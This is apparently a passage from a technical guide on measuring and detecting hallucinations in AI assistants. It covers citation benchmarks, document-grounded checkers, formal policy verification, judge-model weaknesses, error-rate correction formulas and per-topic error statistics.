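The size of the improvement depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by answer. Compared with o3, GPT-5 with reasoning had a 65% lower share of incorrect claims and a 78% lower share of answers with a major error. The choice can also reverse a ranking, since o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by answer. One reason may be that o3 made more claims per answer and so had more chances to make a major error. Both differences between o3 and GPT-4o are small and could be due to chance.

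The two percentages also count different errors. The figure for claims includes minor errors, but the figure for answers does not. If a share $p$ of claims is wrong, an answer has $n$ claims and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error of any kind is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

GPT-5 with reasoning made about 7.5 claims per answer, including the wrong ones, so the estimated chance of at least one wrong claim in an answer is $1-0.955^{7.5}$, or 29%. The same calculation gives about 70% for o3. These are probably overestimates, because Chakrabarti found that errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Still, a reader who sees "4.8% of answers" could easily assume that the other 95.2% are free of errors.

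OpenAI used a different procedure for two public sets of questions that ask for long answers. The model o3 first listed the claims in each answer. Another instance of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. Its prompt included the user's question and the whole answer, so it can work out what pronouns such as "it" refer to without a separate rewriting step.

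An operator whose customers act on whole answers should record the share of answers with at least one harmful error. The share of wrong claims is more useful to the staff who find and fix the errors.

### Invented sources and misused sources

A model can cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real source that doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues measured both with HalluHard, a benchmark they published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The tested model's prompts include an instruction to cite sources for its factual claims.

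The checker extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for the source. Unlike SAFE, it can download full web pages and PDFs, and it stops searching when it has enough evidence. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or its text does not support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and lists "time-sensitive knowledge" among its topics, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

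For programming, the checker judges each answer as a whole and looks for packages and functions that do not exist. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
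| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search made a large difference in research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming. The average is hard to interpret because it combines the share of wrong claims in three fields with the share of wrong answers in the fourth.

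Fan and colleagues also report how many research claims failed each test. The number of claims with a real source that did not support them is the total number of hallucinated claims minus those whose source was missing or misdescribed.

| Model | Web search | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 47.2% |
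| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2, web search removed most of the invented sources but hardly changed the share of claims that misused a real one. The researchers note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them. A program that only checks whether each cited paper exists would catch fewer than one in four of the hallucinated research claims that Claude made with web search, and about one in eight of GPT-5.2's.

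These rates are far above what most users would see, because the questions are deliberately difficult and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Without reasoning or web search, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

In the three fields where the models had to cite sources, hallucinations became more common in later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. It therefore makes sense to check citations after each answer, before a false one becomes part of the next prompt.

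### Checking against the operator's own documents

An insurer's assistant can still hallucinate when it has policy documents to draw on. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory statements even when given relevant text.

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, uses a small language model to extract claims and an entailment model to check them. It divides the source document into halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, and also keeps it whole. This gives up to 31 overlapping passages. The entailment model compares each claim $c$ with each passage $k$, and HallDetect computes

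$$s(c)=\max_k P(\text{support}\mid k,c)-\max_k P(\text{contradiction}\mid k,c).$$

The two maximums can come from different passages. One sentence may support a claim while another, ten pages later, contradicts it. The paper gives illustrative probabilities for the council summary, with its first sentence as a single claim:

| Claim | Best support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
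| The council approved the $4.2 million plan | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed it | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer, so one confidently contradicted claim is enough. If all the scores are positive, it computes

$$H=1-\sqrt[n]{s(c_1)\,s(c_2)\cdots s(c_n)}$$

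for the $n$ claims and flags the answer if $H$ is at least 0.5.

This rule is less reliable for additions that the document neither supports nor contradicts. The parking claim scored below zero only because the entailment model gave a sentence about bus routes a weak contradiction score of 0.21. If that score had been 0.02, the claim would have scored 0.04. In an answer with nine other claims that each score 0.9, $H$ would then be 0.34 and the answer would pass. An operator who wants every claim to have support should also set a minimum score for each one. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, so part of a longer answer may go unchecked.

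On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the summaries with hallucinations, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. Its precision was 58% to 64%. Giving the entailment model the whole article and summary at once raised precision to 83% but lowered recall to 52%. On summaries of dialogues, HallDetect's precision was 21% to 22%, so nearly four in five of the summaries it flagged had no hallucinations. The researchers chose small, compressed models from 2024 that run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. This could suit an operator who can't send confidential documents to another company, but better models might give better results. The main problem was pronouns separated from the names they referred to, which led to false contradictions.

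*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts the metamorphic relations of MetaQA to retrieved text. It applies MetaQA's rewordings and negations to each claim, and a judge model checks every version against the passages the assistant retrieved. As in MetaQA, each claim gets an average score from 0 to 1. The answer's score is the highest of its claim scores.

For the mayor's claim, the judge might reject "Ortiz was against the plan" and accept "Ortiz did not oppose the plan", which gives a score of 1. For the parking claim, it should answer "not sure" to both the rewordings and the negations. Each "not sure" counts as 0.5, so the score is exactly 0.5, the same as the example threshold. The paper describes the rule in one place as flagging scores above the threshold and in another as flagging scores at or above it. Flagging only scores above the threshold would let a completely unsupported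 addition pass, so operators who use this method should also flag scores equal to it.

The researchers, who work at the car-parts supplier Forvia, tried 26 versions on 67 answers about 23 internal documents. The version with the highest F1 caught all 31 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 4 of the 36 others. Over five repeated runs, it averaged 99% recall and 85% precision. These results are promising but uncertain, because the team chose the best versions and reported their scores on the same 67 answers. It had also edited some of the answers to add or remove unsupported details, and inserted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself.

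*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents RT4CHART, a later system that also splits answers into claims and checks them against the retrieved text. It returns detailed evidence with its verdicts so that a reviewer can see the basis for each one.

### Why an answer can match its document and still be false

HallDetect and MetaRAG both treat the document as correct, so they can miss a false claim when the document is outdated or is the wrong one. Suppose the insurer shortened the deadline for reporting a theft from 30 days to 14 in March but left the old handbook in the collection. If the assistant retrieves the old handbook and answers "30 days", the claim is false even though the handbook fully supports it. The same happens if the assistant retrieves the home insurance policy for a customer who has travel insurance.

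Checking a claim against more than the retrieved passages can reveal that sources disagree. If HallDetect had both handbooks, the old one would strongly support "30 days" and the new one would strongly contradict it. The score would be close to zero, which could prompt someone to remove the old handbook. But this comparison can't detect a mistake that every document contains.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In an invented example from Sok and colleagues, a user asks whether pregnant women can take ibuprofen for back pain, and the retrieved text includes a warning against it in the third trimester. An answer that only describes how ibuprofen relieves pain might contain no unsupported claims. Because the check covers only the claims in the answer, it doesn't detect the missing warning. To catch the omission, the test needs a list of facts that the answer must include.

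### Translating a policy into formal rules

Comparing claims with passages works poorly when an answer depends on several conditions. An insurance policy may have no sentence stating whether it covers a 70-year-old with a particular illness who is taking an eight-month trip. A program can instead turn the policy into logical rules and calculate the answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells such a system, called Automated Reasoning checks.

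The AWS documentation *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how the operator uploads a document and language models translate it into variables and rules, which staff then test and correct. When the assistant answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver compares them with the rules. A solver is a program that works out whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.

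*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, defines the main verdicts. Let $M$ be the rules, $P$ the facts the customer and assistant have stated, and $C$ the assistant's conclusion.

- Valid: $M$ and $P$ together imply $C$.
- Invalid: $M$ and $P$ together imply that $C$ is false.
- Satisfiable: $C$ could be true or false, depending on something that nobody has stated.
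- Impossible: $P$ conflicts with $M$.

In the paper's example, a park charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee. They can also buy credits for $0.60 each. Each credit is worth $1 towards admission, and credits can cover up to half the fee, but anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

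| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Cash, including $9 for the credits | $32.50 | $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The solver returns "satisfiable" and shows both cases, so the chatbot can revise its answer to mention credits. Two Claude models from 2025 wrongly accepted the original answer when the researchers asked them to check it.

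The solver's calculation is exact, but it depends on what the words mean. In the table, the tax applies to the cash the visitor spends. If "final expense" meant the full fee of $38.13, the tax would be $3.81, the total would be $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be right. The calculation can't show which reading is correct, so someone who knows the park's practice has to decide that when checking the rules.

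### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS gives its own accuracy figure in the title of its launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). An and colleagues measure soundness, a narrower quantity defined as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly approves an answer. They checked 563 question-answer pairs three times each.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
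|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The system approved 179 answers in 1,689 decisions, and 10 of those approvals (5.6%) were wrong. Wrong approvals were 0.6% of all decisions, so soundness was 99.4%, but a system that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The system approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about 42% of its decisions were right overall. If every answer without approval counts as flagged, it flagged 98% of the incorrect answers (recall) and 85% of the correct ones (false-alarm rate).

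The researchers argue that in banking or health care a wrong approval does much more harm than a delay, and that an unapproved answer can go back to the assistant for revision. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, which still leaves more than half for staff or some other check. Most of the test answers were mechanical alterations, such as a removed condition, so their errors may differ from the mistakes that models make in use.

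### Where the translation fails

In one example, an airline's refund policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When an answer correctly offered a refund to a passenger who had been denied boarding, the system returned "impossible" because the facts triggered two conflicting rules.

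Staff spent several hours correcting this policy. On 62 test answers, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers the system approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of these answers were new to the people making the corrections, so the gain on other questions could be smaller. An and colleagues also mention tables, cross-references, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits as causes of faulty translations.

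To catch translation errors, the system has three language models translate the answer separately and by default requires all three translations to agree. This raised soundness from 98.4% to 99.4% but lowered the share of correct answers approved from 28% to 15%. Agreement does not help if all three models mistranslate a sentence in the same way. The extra translations contribute to an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.

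A translation can leave out a crucial fact even if everything it includes is correct. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the system may return "valid".

*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two repair tools that AWS added in June 2026. One rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations. The other finds rule changes that would make the operator's tests pass. The second tool saves time, but it may change a correct rule to match a test whose expected result is wrong. Staff should therefore read the changed rules and withhold some tests from the tool.

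Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs no expected results. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then compares the two logical versions. If they differ, the method looks for the step that introduced the error and tries to repair it. The team tested this on Texas transport and wildlife laws. Agreement between the two versions suggests but doesn't prove that the translation is right, because an exception dropped in the first step will also be missing from the English version and the second translation.

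## How often are the automated checkers wrong?

Researchers measure how often a checker is wrong by running it on answers already labelled right or wrong and counting the disagreements. The result depends on the labels as well as the checker. Suppose a fifth of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, a tenth of those labelled right are actually wrong, and these mistakes are random. Even a perfect checker would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.85. Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern can make a poor checker look good if its scores follow the same pattern.

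### Labels based on shared words

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this problem with ROUGE-L, a score that many studies use to label answers. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that an answer and the stored answer share in the same order. If they share $m$ words, the answer has $n$ words and the stored answer has $r$, the score is

$$\frac{2m}{n+r}.$$

The usual rule treats an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the stored answer is "Jon Fosse", an $n$-word answer containing both words scores $4/(n+2)$, which is below 0.3 when $n$ is 12 or more, so a correct full sentence can count as a hallucination. But if the stored answer is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "15 October 1998" scores 0.67 and passes.

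Three people labelled 200 answers by Mistral 7B, including many on which ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. However, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary answers, where the two methods disagree less often.

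The researchers then evaluated six hallucination detectors against each kind of label. The table gives the AUROC of three of them, averaged over three sets of questions. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations differ between sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
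| Average token probability | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest drop was for token probability on Mistral's answers to real Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. Word-overlap labels did not inflate every result, however. Two of the three detectors in the table did slightly better on Llama with judge labels.

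Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, and some detectors also rate long answers as more suspect, so the two agree even when the answer is right. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, the AUROC on the Google searches rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although the answers contained no new facts.

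Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length also helps to detect them. With judge labels and a few example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, below semantic entropy at 0.773 and token probability at 0.784. Length therefore matched some complex methods but not the best ones. Before adopting a new detector, an operator should check that it beats answer length on their own data.

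### Comparing checks across tasks and models

Published scores are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, questions and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers from four models, using 17 datasets that include trivia, summaries, mathematics, programming and tool use. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The table gives the average AUROC over all the datasets for six of the detectors. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers, and SEP is a probe that predicts semantic entropy.

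| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.696 | 0.679 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Average token probability | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| SAPLMA | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
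| SEP | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.622 | 0.692 |

SAPLMA came first or second among the 16 methods on every model, but it had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same datasets. Reading a model's activations does not guarantee accuracy. SEP, which also reads them, was nearly as good as SAPLMA on Llama 3.1 8B but far behind it on Qwen3 8B. CCS, another method that reads activations, averaged only 0.567 on Llama 3.2 3B.

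How well a checker works depends as much on the task as on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 for tool use but only 0.67 for news summaries. SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model scored 0.81 for school mathematics and 0.53 for questions that require a scientific theorem. When Llama 3.2 3B judged its own programs, the AUROC differed even between two sets of programming tasks, at 0.87 on HumanEval and 0.68 on MBPP. Chance probably explains part of that gap, because the test used only a fifth of HumanEval's 164 tasks.

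Semantic entropy scored much lower here than the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024. The newer comparison used five samples instead of ten, newer models, and some tasks the method wasn't designed for. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.71 on trivia but about 0.51 on school mathematics.

In a smaller comparison, the best detector depended on how the scores were combined. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers. Four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of three sets. Over all 600 answers, asking the model to rate its own answer had the highest AUROC, at 0.688. Comparing repeated answers scored 0.638, and semantic entropy 0.527. When Cherif instead averaged the scores for each combination of model and question set, comparing repeated answers came first with 0.686, and self-rating fell to 0.627.

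The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Google searches and 2.5% on school science questions. Because the three sets differed so much in difficulty, a detector that scored answers only by which set the question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91 over the 600 answers. This is far better than any of the six real detectors, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to questions from the same set. Calculating the AUROC separately for each set and averaging the results avoids this problem, but the average can depend on very few errors. The AUROC of 0.932 for comparing repeated answers to the science questions is based on five wrong answers.

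Three of the detectors, including semantic entropy, also rated correct answers as slightly more suspect than wrong ones. Cherif reversed these scores before reporting the results. An operator could do the same only after labelling some answers, and would have to check that the reversal still helped on new answers.

Studies also treat abstentions differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave abstentions out of OpenHalDet's scores. A detector that recognises refusals easily would do better in the first study than in the second. Detectors trained in one field also don't reliably work in another. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained detectors on programs, mathematics and medical questions. Some worked in a second field, but transfer from one field to another did not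 guarantee transfer in the reverse direction.

### Real conversations

Many test sets contain errors that a model was told to make, with an instruction such as "write a plausible but false answer". *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead introduces AuthenHallu, a test set built from 400 real conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023, each with two questions and two answers. People found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%.

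Six open models then judged each answer without sources or a web search. Qwen3 32B did best overall, with an F1 of 0.64. It caught 162 of the 251 hallucinations (65%) and wrongly flagged 94 of the 549 other answers (17%). Gemma 3 27B caught more hallucinations (72%) but wrongly flagged 28% of the other answers. Mistral 7B caught only 28% of the hallucinations, and its F1 of 0.38 was lower than the 0.48 a program would get by flagging every answer.

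These scores look less poor when compared with the agreement between people. The average F1 between two annotators was 0.74 on the half of the conversations that all three labelled, so even a careful person would probably not score close to 1. The definition of hallucination was also broad enough to include answers that did not match the request. For example, when a user asked how to make amphetamine and the chatbot only described the drug, the annotators called the answer a hallucination. A judge that checks only for false statements would not flag that answer.

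Judges appear to do better on constructed examples than on real errors, but there is no direct comparison. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) cites accuracies of 86.5% for GPT-4o and 80.1% for Llama 3 70B on HaluBench, a set designed for testing hallucination detectors. On AuthenHallu, the later Llama 3.3 70B was right about 72% of the time, and a judge that passed every answer would have been right 69% of the time. HaluBench also supplies a source text with each answer, which makes the judge's task easier, so the difference in accuracy does not show how much harder real errors are to detect. It still suggests that an insurer should not expect a judge to match its HaluBench accuracy when customers ask questions that the insurer's documents do not cover.

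### Languages with less training data

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and about two thirds lower in Bengali and Urdu. The AUROC of a probe fell much less, by 6% in Bengali and 11% in Urdu.

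On science and mathematics questions, the probe's average fell by 18%, from 0.80 in English to about 0.66 in Bengali. The percentage understates the drop, because the probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Labeling errors may explain some of the decline. For the questions about capitals and other facts, a program marked an answer correct if it contained the stored answer. People agreed with this rule in more than 95% of the English cases they checked, but in only about 88% of those in other languages.

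The probes in these tests learned from labelled answers in the language of the test. When Datta and colleagues trained a probe only on English answers about capitals, its AUROC was a fifth to a third lower in the other languages, and in Urdu it was hardly better than guessing. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu AUROC to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on Urdu alone. An operator who adds a new language therefore needs labelled answers in that language, even if the detector works well in English.

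### Weaknesses of judge models

A judge model may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it is checking, and adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ren and colleagues had Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B vote on whether each AuthenHallu answer contained a hallucination. If the three had made independent errors, the majority would have wrongly flagged about 12% of the answers without hallucinations. It actually flagged 20%, which was worse than Qwen3 alone. A vote among five models did not beat Qwen3 either. The judges may have learned the same falsehoods, but ambiguous answers and mistakes in the human labels would also make their errors overlap.

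The overlap is greatest when a model judges its own answers. In OpenHalDet, this method had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.72. A judge may also rate its own answers more highly because their style and reasoning match what it would produce. To measure this, an operator can have people label answers from the judge and from another model, then compare how often the judge approves wrong answers from each. Comparing only the share of answers the judge flags is not enough, because one model may make fewer errors.

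Confident wording can also influence a judge, although it is weak evidence that an answer is true. In OpenHalDet, the numerical confidence ratings that models gave for their answers had an average AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. An operator can use a metamorphic relation to test whether a judge relies too much on tone. The operator adds "definitely" or "without any doubt" to a false claim, such as "the deadline is 60 days", and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Adding "possibly" is a worse test because it changes what the answer claims.

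A judge that searches for evidence depends on what the search returns. One of Cherif's detectors retrieved passages for each claim and compared them using an entailment model. It multiplied the probability of support by the relevance of the passage, so a claim scored as supported only if both were high. Almost every answer, right or wrong, scored about 0.94 on a scale where 1 means no support. The reported AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. A separate judge model passed nearly every answer, although more than half were wrong. Both ran on a single free graphics card, so these results are weak evidence about large judges with good search tools. But an operator can test any checker for the same fault by giving it some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong, and checking whether nearly all of them get the same score.

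### Correcting a measured error rate

An imperfect checker can still give a good estimate of how many answers are wrong. Qwen3 flagged 256 of the 800 AuthenHallu answers, or 32%, and the true share was 31.4%. This was luck, because its 94 false alarms nearly offset the 89 hallucinations it missed. When the errors don't cancel out, researchers can use a small set of human labels to correct the estimate. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

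Let $\pi$ be the true share of wrong answers, $f$ the share that the checker flags and $R$ its recall. Let $S$ be its specificity, the share of correct answers that it passes, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged answers are the wrong answers that the checker catches plus the correct answers that it flags by mistake:

$$f=\pi R+(1-\pi)(1-S).$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\pi=\frac{f+S-1}{R+S-1}.$$

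Suppose the insurer's checker flags 12% of answers and has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of wrong answers is then $0.07/0.75$, or about 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 would be wrong. The checker would flag 75 of these and miss 19 (the numbers are rounded). It would also flag 45 correct answers, for a total of 120 flags.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurately recall and specificity were measured. If they were measured on 100 wrong and 200 correct answers labelled by people, the margin of error on the 9.3% is about 4 percentage points either way, even if the checker has processed 10,000 live answers. Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because most answers are correct and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. With a specificity of 0.97 the estimate would be 11.7%, and with 0.93 it would be 6.8%. When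 errors are rare, labelling more correct answers therefore often improves the estimate more than labelling more wrong ones.

How the insurer chooses answers for labelling also matters. Suppose staff label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers from the example above. They will find about 62 wrong answers in the first group and 2 in the second, and might conclude that the checker catches 62 of 64 errors, or 97%. Its real recall is 80%, because there are over seven times as many unflagged answers as flagged ones. Staff can instead weight each group by its share of all answers, which gives the error rate directly:

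$$0.12\times0.62+0.88\times0.021\approx0.093.$$

This needs new labels each time, whereas the formula with recall and specificity can reuse old ones.

Reusing these values is safe only while the checker's recall and specificity stay the same. Suppose the insurer installs a new model that makes as many errors as before, but more subtle ones, so that recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The checker now flags 9.2% of answers, and the formula with the old values gives an error rate of 5.6%. The insurer would think that errors had fallen by 40%, although the true error rate had not changed. A new topic, language, document collection or version of the judge can cause the same problem. After any such change, staff need to label a new sample.

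The correction also fails if the checker is barely better than guessing, because $R+S-1$ is then close to zero. For Mistral 7B on AuthenHallu, $R+S-1$ was about 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimate by five points. If the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number of errors. This can happen by chance when errors are rare, but a clearly negative result means the assumed specificity is too low for the current answers.

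## How can a suite find the kinds of question on which a model tends to hallucinate?

An operator cannot tell from an overall error rate what to fix. If an insurer's assistant gets 9% of its answers wrong, the errors may be spread across every subject, or most of them may concern claims abroad. In the second case, the insurer can rewrite its documents on those claims or send questions about them to staff.

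The insurer first labels a sample of answers as right or wrong, using people or a checker whose accuracy it has measured. A program then sorts the questions into input groups and computes the error rate of each. The groups can be based on things the insurer already records, such as policy type, language or date, or on features of the question, such as whether it asks for a number or concerns a little-known subject. A program can also group questions with similar meanings, but someone then has to give each group a descriptive name, such as "claims abroad" instead of "cluster 17", so that staff know which documents to check.

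### Error rates by topic

Ren and colleagues used a program to form the topics for AuthenHallu, their collection of real conversations from 2023. The program turned the first question of each conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and grouped questions with similar numbers. It then picked 25 typical words from each group, and GPT-4o used these to name the group. The researchers dropped groups consisting mainly of requests for stories or computer code, because the answers are hard to grade objectively. This left 24 topics, ten of which are in the table.

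| Topic | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medical and health information | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |
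| Humor and jokes | 0% |

Six of the 24 topics had a rate of 0%. Most of these consist of greetings, jokes or tests of the chatbot, where there is little to get wrong.

Two groups with the same error rate can need different repairs. Many users in the dates group probably wanted the current date, since the group's typical words include "today", "yesterday" and "current". A model doesn't have access to the current date unless the software puts it in the prompt, which is easy to do. Errors in mathematics require a calculator or a better model.

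A group's name can also obscure what the group contains. One topic is called "Cooking, Recipes & Dangerous Content", and its typical words include "pizza", "cake", "bomb" and "meth". The program had apparently grouped questions about how to make things. The topic's rate of 18% is therefore not a useful estimate for either recipes or bombs, and someone should read a few dozen questions from a group before acting on its name.

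The rates are out of date. The answers came from 25 models, and nearly half of the conversations were with one small model, Vicuna-13B.

### How many answers does a group need?

The published table gives percentages without the number of conversations behind them. With 400 conversations and 24 topics, the average is about 17 conversations, or 33 answers, per topic. The 17.07% rate for business writing requires at least 41 answers, 7 of them with errors. But the 36.36% for medical questions could come from 4 errors in 11 answers, and a rate of 60% could come from 3 in 5.

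A rate from so few answers is very uncertain. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is wrong, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 6 errors in 10 answers, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. This includes AuthenHallu's overall rate of 31.4%, so ten answers would not establish that the topic is worse than average. For 60 errors in 100 answers, the interval is narrower, from 50% to 69%. Even with no errors in 10 answers, the true rate could be as high as 28%, so the 0% in the table is not a good reason to rely on a chatbot for legal questions.

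Answers from the same conversation also provide less information than the same number of answers from separate conversations. AuthenHallu's 251 hallucinated answers come from 163 conversations with two answers each, so both answers are hallucinated in 88 of them. If errors were independent, this would happen in only about 39 conversations. An operator who treats every answer as independent will therefore get intervals that are too narrow. Calculating them from one answer per conversation is safer.

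### Chance findings

Even with a correct interval for each group, an operator who looks at many groups will find some that seem bad by chance. Suppose 24 groups all have the same true error rate, and a statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one as unusual. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%. The group with the highest measured error rate is also the one whose rate is most likely to have been raised by chance, so that measurement will usually be above the group's true rate.

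In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts. They checked which of 34 properties of the questions and texts were linked to errors. In the first half of the data, the error rate was 36 percentage points lower for texts dense with names. The p-value, meaning the chance of a difference at least this large if the property had nothing to do with errors, was 0.008. This would be strong evidence if they had tested only one property, but on the questions they had held back, the difference was only 5 points.

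A standard correction called Benjamini–Hochberg would have caught this. The operator puts the p-values of all $L$ groups in order from smallest to largest, and chooses the share $q$ of false findings to tolerate. The correction accepts the first $r$ groups, where $r$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{qr}{L}.$$

With 34 properties and $q=0.10$, the smallest p-value must be at most $0.10/34$, or about 0.003, to pass, unless enough others are also small. The p-value of 0.008 therefore fails.

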